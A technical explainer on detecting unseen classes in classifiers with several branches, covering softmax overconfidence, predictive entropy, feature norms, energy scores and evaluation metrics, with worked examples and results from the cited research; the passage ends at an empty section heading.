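# Detecting unseen classes from predictive entropy and feature norm in classifiers with several branches

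## What happens when a classifier meets a class it has not learned?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs outputs "cat" or "dog" for every photograph, even one of a duck, because its list has no other entry. Detecting an unseen class means using quantities the classifier already computes to infer that an input probably belongs to none of the listed classes.

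In a classifier with several branches, each branch makes its own prediction over its own list of classes. The branches may be, for example, output layers on a shared network or separately trained models in a group. A class missing from one branch's list may be on another's, so the classifier does not always have to reject an input that is unfamiliar to one branch. The entropy of a branch's predicted probabilities and the norm of its feature vector can help warn that an input is unfamiliar to that branch. Both take little extra computation because the classifier already produces the probabilities and feature vector when it classifies an image.

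### From image to answer

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The output of a late hidden layer, often several hundred numbers long, is the feature vector. The final layer holds one set of weights per class. It multiplies the feature vector by those weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum is the class's logit, a raw score that can take any value. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

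p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest probability is the prediction.

Suppose a photograph of a cat yields a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so softmax gives cat a probability of 54.6 / 57.3, or 95%. Logits of 1 and −2 would give the same 95%, as would 14 and 11, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. An image that fits neither class well can therefore get the same probabilities as a clear photograph of a cat.

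The probabilities also sum to 1 whatever the image shows, so with two classes the larger probability cannot fall below 50%. Bendale and Boult pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) that a network always has a most likely class, and that one can only hope an unknown input will leave every class with a low probability, which often does not happen. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

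### A duck and a horse

*Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier with two branches on a shared network. Branch A learns cat and dog, and branch B learns duck and frog. Cat and dog are branch A's own classes. Duck is an other-branch class for A, because only B learned it. Horse is an unknown class, because neither branch learned it.

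| Image | For branch A (cat, dog) | For branch B (duck, frog) | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | own class | other-branch class | trust A |
| Duck | other-branch class | own class | trust B |
| Horse | unknown class | unknown class | reject |

Branch A's training included neither ducks nor horses, so it cannot teach the branch to tell them apart. The two cases differ because branch B has learned the duck but not the horse. Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the classes or data a model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from elsewhere. These terms obscure the difference between the two cases, because the duck is OOD for branch A but ID for the classifier as a whole. Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between the two levels. Detecting what is OOD for one branch helps to choose the branch, while detecting what is OOD for the whole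 system is the conventional problem of recognizing something never seen before.

Choosing the branch has a tidy mathematical form. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the probability of a class into two factors. For the duck:

P(duck) = P(duck | duck or frog) × P(duck or frog)

Branch B supplies the left-hand factor. If B gives duck a probability of 0.9 but the system gives B's group of classes only 0.3, duck's final probability is 0.27, however well B tells ducks from frogs. Kim and colleagues proved that the whole system's error, measured by the usual training loss, is at most the sum of the errors of the two factors. They also showed how to get the missing factor from OOD detectors. Each branch has a detector that scores how likely the image is to belong to that branch's classes, and dividing each score by the sum of the scores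 gives the factor for that branch.

That division works for the duck but fails for the horse. Suppose the detectors correctly give the horse low scores, 0.05 from branch A and 0.15 from branch B. The division turns these into 0.25 and 0.75, so the classifier leans quite firmly towards "duck or frog". The theory assumes that every test image belongs to some branch, but the horse belongs to neither. Detecting this requires the undivided scores, because comparing the branches can only show which fits better.

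### Where such branches come from

Class-incremental learning is the most direct source of classes that a classifier has not learned. A model learns classes in successive groups, called tasks, and must then classify among all of them without being told the group. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) gives the standard conditions, which are that no class appears in two tasks and that data from earlier tasks are no longer available once a new task starts. One remedy for the resulting forgetting is to give each task its own output layer, or head, and its own adapter, a small trainable module inside a shared network. Later training then doesn't change the old heads, but every head now runs on every image. Gupta and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, so four of the five heads have not learned the class of any given test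 image. A class can also change category during training. For example, a duck is an unknown class until branch B exists, and an other-branch class after that.

The same situation arises when data is split between owners rather than arriving over time. In federated learning, owners train a shared system without handing over their raw data, and each may hold only some of the classes. *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where each owner runs its model on a public set of unlabelled images and sends only the predictions to a server, which combines them. For each owner, it sorts classes into majority classes, minority classes with few examples, and missing classes. The minority classes blur the distinction drawn above, because they count as the branch's own but predictions for them tend to drift towards the majority classes.

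An owner also has trouble measuring how well its classifier handles unseen classes, because the examples it sets aside for checking come only from the classes it holds. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for training on encrypted contributions from several owners, uses a test in which each owner holds a few of 77 classes. An owner in this test cannot measure its accuracy on the rest, and setting aside more of its data does not remove the bias.

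Sometimes one designer holds all the data and divides the classes on purpose. Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* to keep common classes from crowding out rare ones. They took a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 1,000 classes of very unequal size, and trained separate experts for the 391 classes with many pictures, the 473 in the middle and the 136 with fewer than 20 each. For the last expert, the remaining 864 are other-branch classes. Sharma and colleagues could show each expert examples of inputs it should reject. A head in class-incremental learning or an owner in a federated system may never get such examples, which is much of the appeal of signals that don't need data from other branches.

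### The signals and how to score them

Predictive entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the predicted class probabilities. It is low when one class dominates and highest when all classes are equally likely. For branch A, which has two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 2 (about 0.69), when the two are equally likely. The maximum increases with the number of classes, so *GMM-COMET* (2026), a method for adapting a trained classifier to new data, divides the entropy by the logarithm of that number. *GMM-COMET* also warns that a classifier trained on a fixed set of classes may not reliably produce high entropy for inputs from outside that set.

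The feature norm is the length of the feature vector. It is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries (5 for a vector with entries 3 and 4). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that the feature norm tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images.

To test such a signal, one turns it into a score that should be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs, then compares the two groups' scores. One possible score is branch A's largest predicted probability, a common baseline known as maximum softmax probability (MSP). In an example with invented numbers, four pictures of cats and dogs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four of ducks and frogs score 0.92, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50.

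AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Here, four ID and four OOD pictures make 16 pairs. The two highest-scoring ID pictures score above all four OOD pictures, the one at 0.90 scores above three, and the one at 0.60 scores above two. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

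FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. With only four ID pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold drops to 0.60. The OOD pictures at 0.92 and 0.70 are then accepted too, giving an FPR95 of 50%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs that look least typical. If the lowest-scoring ID picture had scored 0.80 instead of 0.60, FPR95 would halve to 25%, while AUROC would rise only to 0.88.

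These invented values are close to real ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.816 and an FPR95 of 57% for MSP, with ImageNet as the ID data and five sets of OOD images.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, and for a branch they are usually the majority. In the five-head version of CIFAR-10, with equally many test images per class, four in five images are OOD for any given head. At an FPR95 of 50%, a head would accept 95% of the images from its own classes and half of the rest, so about two thirds of the images it accepted would be OOD.

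### Two research fields, one problem

In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined open-set recognition as the task of classifying known classes and rejecting the rest. Three years later, Bendale and Boult applied the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer. For each class, they averaged the logit vectors of the training images that the network had classified correctly. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a statistical model suited to extreme values, to the largest distances between those images' logit vectors and the class average. Given a new image, OpenMax measures the distance from its logit vector to the averages of the top-scoring classes. It reduces those classes' logits according to the distance and adds the amount removed to a new "unknown" entry. It then applies softmax to the extended list of logits.

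OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, an early image network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test images were 50,000 from those classes, 15,000 from 360 ImageNet categories that the network had never seen, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images, which people can't recognize but which receive near-certain predictions. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than plain softmax. The gain on real unseen categories was probably smaller, because half of the unfamiliar images were fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting.

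Bendale and Boult kept a confidence threshold alongside OpenMax because a photograph of a kind of shark the classifier has not learned can produce nearly the same pattern of activity as one it has learned, only weaker overall. This difference in strength is relevant to feature norms.

OOD detection took shape slightly later, with Hendrycks and Gimpel's MSP baseline. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared the two fields in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and concluded that both tackle the same problem but test methods differently. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers usually take unfamiliar images from other datasets. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. According to Miyai, Yang and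 colleagues in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, the boundary had effectively disappeared by 2024, at least in work on models that link images and text.

The difference between open-set and OOD tests still matters for branches. A duck shown to branch A is much more like an open-set test than an OOD test, since the duck picture has the same source and style as the cats and dogs. Sharma and colleagues call this a hard problem for the same reason, because their experts must reject images from the same dataset they were trained on. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, MSP reached an average AUROC of 0.934 when the unfamiliar images came from other datasets and 0.889 on the standard open-set tests.

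Average results can make detection on harder datasets look better than it is. In tests on held-out classes in *TriScore* (2026), MSP has an AUROC of 0.961 for handwritten digits and 0.717 for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the threshold that accepted 95% of images from known classes also accepted 65% of images from unseen classes.

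## Why is a branch confident about classes it never saw, and what harm does that do?

Several causes may together lead branch A, which has learned only cat and dog, to give a duck a 98% probability of being a cat. Some follow from the formulas for softmax and the training loss. Others depend on what the network has learned to detect, and only experiments can show how much they contribute.

### Softmax discards the level of the logits

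Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, (5, 1) and (−5, −9) both give the first class a probability of 0.982. The energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, is 5.02 for the first pair and −4.98 for the second. Comparing the two scores on the same network gives some idea of the information softmax loses. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from six other collections. The average FPR95 was 49.5% with the largest softmax probability and 26.8% with the energy score. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the energy score lowered it by less, from 79.8% to 70.9%.

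So the level is informative but not reliable, because ordinary training doesn't require it to be low for unfamiliar images. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them.

### The training loss contains no absent classes

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which for one training image is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Branch A trains only on images of cats and dogs. Two versions of the branch could give identical probabilities for all of those images, while one gives ducks a 50% probability of being cats and the other gives them 99.9%. Both would have the same training loss, because the loss is computed only on the training images, so training does not penalize confidence about ducks.

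This makes overconfidence possible but not inevitable. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 in standard tests, which is far better than guessing. They also show that a classifier's accuracy on its own classes is a poor guide to how well it detects unseen ones. They trained a small network on three handwritten digits several times, either fixing the final layer's weights in different arrangements or letting the network learn them, and then showed it pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% under every arrangement, but AUROC was high only when the weight vectors pointed in evenly spread directions or when the network could learn them freely.

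The situation is worse for a branch that has an output for a class but no examples of it. This is common in federated learning, where the owners often share one list of classes. For each training image, cross-entropy pushes down the logit of every wrong class, in proportion to the probability the branch gave that class. An absent class is wrong for every image, so training pushes its logit down each time, and the branch learns never to predict it.

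Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a shared model further on one owner's data and compared its accuracy on each class before and after. Accuracy fell markedly on the classes the owner lacked, in one case almost to zero, and the model often assigned their images to the owner's most common classes. A correction for unequal class sizes did not prevent this. It multiplies each class's exponential in the softmax by that class's share of the owner's data. An absent class has a share of zero, so it drops out of the loss.

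### Training keeps enlarging the logits

A third cause makes confidence grow even after the classifier has learned its own classes. Wei and colleagues derived it by splitting the logit vector f into its length ‖f‖ (the L2 norm) and its direction f̂. The cross-entropy for an image of class y is then:

L = −log [ exp(‖f‖ f̂_y) / Σ_i exp(‖f‖ f̂_i) ]

Once the correct class has the largest logit, scaling up all the logits by the same factor always lowers the loss without changing the prediction. If the first class is correct, logits of (2, 1) give it a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Multiplying both logits by five gives (10, 5), a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits of images the network already classifies correctly. Unfamiliar images pass through the same weights, so their logits grow too. In the CIFAR-10 network,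 the average length (norm) of the logit vector was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for photographs of house numbers.

LogitNorm, the remedy Wei and colleagues proposed, divides the logits by their own length during training:

L = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_i exp(f_i / (τ‖f‖)) ]

Here τ is a constant, set to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Stretching the logits no longer changes the loss, so training can lower it only by improving their direction. At test time the classifier applies softmax to the raw logits. After this training, the average logit norm was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers. The familiar images therefore had logits three times as long, compared with 17% longer under ordinary training.

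Detection improved a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of the largest softmax probability, averaged over the six unfamiliar collections, fell from 49.52% to 15.65%, while accuracy hardly changed (94.75% before, 94.69% after). On CIFAR-100, the average fell from 79.82% to 58.49%, but for one collection, photographs of places, the FPR95 fell only from 81.09% to 80.20%.

Detection depends on whether training leaves a gap between the logit norms of familiar and unfamiliar images, so shrinking all the norms together doesn't help. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the logit norm to ordinary cross-entropy. The norms shrank to 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for unfamiliar ones, and FPR95 rose to 57.62%.

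There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this 2022 result to branches. The unfamiliar images came from other collections, such as textures, house numbers and scenes, whereas an other-branch class may come from the same dataset as the branch's own classes. LogitNorm also makes the raw probabilities far too low. The average gap between the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 67 percentage points, compared with 3 under ordinary training. Dividing all the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.4 points. Without that step, a system that compared branches' probabilities directly would tend to select an ordinary branch over one trained with LogitNorm.

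Later work considers causes other than logit growth. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite LogitNorm when they call softmax probabilities an unreliable guide to unknown classes, but the cause they aim to address is the similarity between unknown and known classes.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

The best-known theorem on overconfidence concerns extreme inputs. Many image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, which means that the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

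Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, asked what happens when one takes an input x and multiplies all its values by an ever larger number α. The scaled inputs lie on a straight line, which eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one class pulls further and further ahead of the others. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every x and every ε > 0, there is an α and a class k such that

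p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and that this probability approaches 1 as α goes to infinity. Suppose, for example, that two logits along the line are 2α + 1 and α + 3. At α = 1 they are 3 and 4, and the second class leads with 73%. At α = 10 they are 21 and 13, and the first class has 99.97%.

The theorem has three conditions. The network's units must be piecewise linear, as ReLU and its variant leaky ReLU are. No region may give two classes identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild requirement. And the input values must be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply to photographs, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

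Hein and colleagues tried the construction anyway, multiplying images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them. The limit on pixel values therefore offers little protection against deliberately constructed inputs.

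Hein and colleagues' theorem may still matter for ordinary photographs, but Pearce and colleagues argue that it is misleading because unfamiliar images are not normally familiar images with their pixel values scaled up. One of Hein and colleagues' own experiments supports this view. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Its average top probability on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs. Training a branch to have low confidence on noise therefore doesn't remove its confidence on photographs that resemble its training images.

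### Unseen classes overlap with known ones

Two images of different things can produce nearly the same feature vector. The final layer then gives them almost the same output, and no score computed from those features can separate them. For classes from other branches, this is the most worrying cause, since ducks, cats and dogs are all animals photographed in similar surroundings.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from softmax. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Predictive entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.884. Replacing entropy with a measure of how densely the training images' feature vectors lie around a new image's vector raised the average to 0.926. They attributed this difference of 0.042 to softmax, including cases where the training classes overlap. They attributed the remaining 0.074,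 the gap to a perfect score of 1, to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of familiar ones.

The second figure is an upper estimate, because any weakness in the density measure also counts as overlap. The balance varies widely between datasets. Overlap accounted for 17.5 points and softmax for 2.0 in the network trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.5 and 9.7 in the network trained on pictures of clothing. Overlap nearly disappeared when Pearce and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, but the datasets in that test were as different from one another as satellite images, pets and beans.

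*Known Meets Unknown* addresses overlap using three sets of network traffic from industrial control systems (SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA). In each, Zhao and colleagues made half of the classes unknown and trained a classifier on the rest. They then added random noise to the classifier's weights several times and measured how far the average prediction moved. Predictions for known classes moved more, so the method labels an input unknown if its prediction barely changes. Zhao and colleagues found that this works poorly where known and unknown classes overlap, so they added two stages. The first, a statistical method called ISDA, separates classes by dividing them into subclasses, and the second is a decision tree. Both learn from the training data and the inputs that earlier steps have labelled unknown.

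| Accuracy | SCADA | GAS | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test alone | 71.96% | 72.96% | 99.65% |
| Noise test and ISDA | 78.85% | 93.43% | 99.66% |
| Noise test and decision tree | 99.96% | 82.42% | 99.67% |
| Full method | 99.96% | 95.27% | 99.66% |

GAS provides the best evidence that overlap matters. ISDA, the stage meant to reduce overlap, raised accuracy on GAS by about 20 points, and the full method recognized 88.7% of unknown inputs, compared with 53.7% for OpenMax. The evidence from SCADA is weaker. All of the improvement there came from the decision tree, and an older method without these stages had already reached 99.89%, so the classes can't have been very hard to separate.

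The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from handling overlap. The added stages learn from the unlabelled test inputs, which include the unknown classes, and Zhao and colleagues chose their settings using a validation set that contained examples of those classes. A branch that must assess a single new image using only its training data has neither advantage.

### Does a shorter class list make matters worse?

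Branches often choose among only a few classes, which likely inflates their confidence. If the top logit exceeds every other logit by 3, the top class gets a probability of 0.95 with two classes, 0.69 with ten and 0.17 with a hundred.

That calculation holds the lead fixed, which real training does not. It also doesn't measure detection, which depends on whether unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones, and a short list of classes raises both scores. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect a short list to make detection easier. It analyses a simplified model in which each class is a round cloud of points and the unfamiliar inputs form another cloud at the centre. Each class is a distance α from the centre and √2 α from every other class. An input's score is a sum over the classes, and closer classes add more.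 A new class is closer to the unfamiliar inputs than to the other classes, so it raises the scores of unfamiliar inputs more than those of inputs from the other classes. The average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore shrinks as the list grows.

Experiments on images mostly point the same way. Hein and colleagues tested ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on the same unfamiliar images:

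| Unfamiliar images | Average top probability, 10 classes | Average top probability, 100 classes | AUROC, 10 classes | AUROC, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.570 | 0.850 | 0.710 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.592 | 0.872 | 0.690 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.827 | 0.672 |

The ten-class network was more confident about unfamiliar images than the hundred-class network, but it separated them better from familiar ones because its confidence on its own test images was higher still (0.949, against 0.751 for the hundred-class network). The ten-class network was also much more accurate, with an error rate of 9% rather than 32%, which confounds the comparison.

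*MOS* (2021), which proposes a detection method for long class lists, varied the number of classes more systematically. On photographs of places, the largest softmax probability had an FPR95 of 14.45% with 50 known classes and 88.02% with 1,000. But the total number of training images stayed at 35,000, so the number per class fell from 700 to 35. In tests on another collection, FPR95 rose by 56.74 points under this arrangement and still rose by 42.34 points when the number of images per class stayed fixed, so scarcer data explains only part of the increase.

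There is less evidence for classifiers with few known classes. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used 2, 4, 6 or 8 CIFAR-10 classes as the known set and reported good detection even with two, but its detector reconstructs features rather than using softmax confidence. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared classifiers with two and three classes on brain signals recorded while people imagined movements. On one dataset, detection seemed easier with two classes, though the difference was statistically significant only for the energy score. On a second dataset, the energy score and two other methods did better with three classes. A third dataset showed no significant difference.

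So there is little sign that a short list makes it harder for a branch to tell its own classes from others. The danger comes from comparing branches. With the same lead of 3, a two-class branch gives a probability of 0.95 and a ten-class branch 0.69, so a rule that picks the highest probability favours the branch with the shorter list, regardless of which branch has learned the class. How often this changes the answer depends on how large the leads are in practice, which none of these experiments measured.

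### A wrong branch outvotes the right one

Suppose branch B gives a duck a 90% probability of being a duck, and branch A gives it a 98% probability of being a cat. A system that picks the class with the highest probability outputs "cat", although branch B was right. More branches mean more chances of such an error. In the five-head version of CIFAR-10, each image belongs to a class that four of the heads have not learned. If each of those four had an independent 20% chance of giving a higher probability than the correct head, at least one would do so for 59% of images.

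In *Towards Addressing Label Skews in One-Shot Federated Learning*, Diao, Li and He attribute the failure of voting to this confidence about unseen classes when each owner holds only some of the classes. Each local model assigns images of classes it lacks to classes it knows, and these mistaken votes outweigh the informed ones. Their setting allows only one round of communication, so the system depends heavily on the vote.

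In one test by Ye and colleagues, each owner held ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. A model with ordinary local training got 72.3% of images right on its owner's own classes but only 7.2% across all classes. A model that got 72% of its owner's tenth of the images right and all the others wrong would score about the same overall.

They then divided CIFAR-10 among ten owners. When each owner held two classes, the group's accuracy was mostly between 27% and 51% with the existing methods they tested. When each held one class, no existing method exceeded 12.7%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. A model trained only on images labelled "frog" can minimize its loss by always answering "frog", so its vote carries almost no information about the image. FedCC, which gives each model an extra output for "unknown" and trains it partly on unlabelled public images, reached 67.3% with the same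 division of classes. The comparison is between whole training methods, so the gain does not come from better voting alone.

### An unknown input passes as known

If no branch has learned a class, no vote among the branches can produce the right answer. For example, the ISIC 2019 challenge asked researchers to classify close-up photographs of skin lesions. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the 25,331 training images cover eight diagnoses, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and nevus, an ordinary mole. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 belong to an "unknown" category that does not appear in the training data. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, which describes an entry in the challenge, lists this category among the main difficulties.

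A classifier that always chooses one of the eight diagnoses gets all 2,047 of those images wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 75% even if it made no other mistakes. Some of the errors would be false alarms, such as calling a lesion melanoma when it is something else. Others could be falsely reassuring, such as calling a lesion that needs treatment an ordinary mole. These are benchmark errors, not recorded injuries to patients, but a clinic can't guarantee that every patient will have one of the eight conditions.

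Such errors are also easy to leave out of the results. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* tests a combination of several models on the same images but excludes the unknown category, because the system has only eight diagnoses, which leaves 6,191 images. If a system classified 80% of these correctly but had no way to reject the excluded images, it would be right on only 60% of the full test set.

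## What does the entropy of a prediction reveal about an unseen class?

For a branch with K classes and predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K, the predictive entropy is

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

The logarithms are natural, which makes the unit a nat, and a class with zero probability adds nothing. Here are three possible predictions from a branch with four classes:

| Prediction | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / log 4 |
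|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Split | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Flat | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The upper limit follows from comparing a prediction with a flat one:

log K − H(p) = Σ p_i log(K p_i)

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the flat distribution. This measure of difference is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So entropy is at most log K, which is 0.69 nats for a two-class branch and 2.30 for a ten-class branch.

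Dividing the entropy by log K gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. Within one branch, every image's entropy is divided by the same number, so the ranking of images and the AUROC stay the same. Between branches, normalising can reverse the order. Suppose a two-class branch and a ten-class branch each give their top class 90%, and the ten-class branch spreads the other 10% evenly. Their entropies are 0.33 and 0.54 nats, so the two-class branch looks more certain. Their normalised entropies are 0.47 and 0.24, so the ten-class branch now looks more certain. Normalising puts the branches on a common scale, but equal values need not mean that an image resembles both branches' training data equally closely.

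### What entropy adds to the largest probability

Entropy is closely related to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If m is the largest probability, then

H(p) = h(m) + (1 − m) H(r)

Here h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) is the entropy of the choice between the top class and all others, and r contains the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term depends only on the MSP, so any information entropy adds must come from the second term, which measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

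A two-class branch has only one other class, so the second term is zero. Entropy and MSP therefore rank every image identically in a branch such as A (cat, dog).

With more than two classes, MSP and entropy can rank images differently. Suppose a ten-class branch gives one image a 60% probability of being a cat and divides the other 40% equally among the other nine classes, and gives a second image 50% for cat and 50% for dog. The first image looks more familiar by MSP (0.60 against 0.50), but the second does by entropy (0.69 nats against 1.55). If the first image shows an animal outside the branch's ten classes and the second shows a cat that looks rather like a dog, entropy ranks them correctly.

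Such cases matter less when a network is nearly always confident. At an MSP of 0.99 with ten classes, the way the remaining probability is spread over the other nine classes can add at most 0.022 nats to the entropy. Consistent with this, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy did not significantly beat MSP on ordinary overconfident networks, though it helped on networks trained with a loss that keeps their predictions less peaked. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who introduced the MSP baseline, also tried the divergence from the uniform distribution, which ranks images exactly as entropy does when the number of classes is fixed. Its results closely followed those of MSP.

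*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a new training loss, reports similar results for both scores on CIFAR-10 networks trained in six ways. Entropy had the higher AUROC every time, but only by about 0.002 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.002 to 0.005 on house numbers. These gaps are much smaller than the variation caused by the random start of training. With ordinary cross-entropy, the AUROC of entropy on house numbers had a standard deviation of 0.034 across runs.

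Other formulas give more weight to small probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines one of them, generalized entropy, which adds up p^γ (1 − p)^γ over the most likely classes, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1, a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.63 and a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87, compared with 0.05 and 0.35 in ordinary entropy. Both formulas use only the softmax probabilities, so neither can recover the level of the logits.

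### Scores that keep the level of the logits

The maximum logit and the energy score do keep that level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derived an exact link between them and MSP. With the energy score signed so that high values mean familiar, it is:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

Both quantities on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the useful signal. The two quantities differ by at most log K, since the MSP is at least 1/K.

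Four sets of logits from a three-class branch show what each score retains:

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 2, −4, −4 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 8, 8, 2 | 0.499 | 0.70 | 8 | 8.69 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 1 | 2.10 |

Only the maximum logit and the energy score separate the top two rows. But neither score reveals the tie between two classes in the third row, which has the highest energy score. The maximum logit depends only on the top class. The energy score includes every class but doesn't show how they compare, so it is nearly the same for the confident prediction in the second row and the flat one in the fourth.

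Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images that resembles the top two rows. On the same network, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six unfamiliar collections, the energy score gave a lower average FPR95 than MSP did (33% against 51%). But its AUROC was lower than MSP's on two of the six, textures (0.852 against 0.885) and house numbers (0.910 against 0.919).

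The maximum logit seems to help most when there are many classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues that an image of a known class can have a low MSP because several known classes look alike and share the probability. The maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858 on a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, but only from 0.901 to 0.902 on CIFAR-10. Much of the gain on the scene network came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of scene types outside the 365, the test most similar to detecting a class from another branch, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

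*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared entropy with the energy score over 25 training runs on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, the average AUROC was 0.944 for entropy and 0.946 for energy. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.894 for entropy and 0.889 for energy. So keeping the level of the logits, which the energy score does, did not help here for unseen classes that resembled the known ones.

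One reason may be that the level also reflects things unrelated to the image. *TriScore* points out that training can leave some classes with persistently higher logits than others, and it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy score. Separately trained branches could differ in the same way, which would make their raw energy scores hard to compare.

### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

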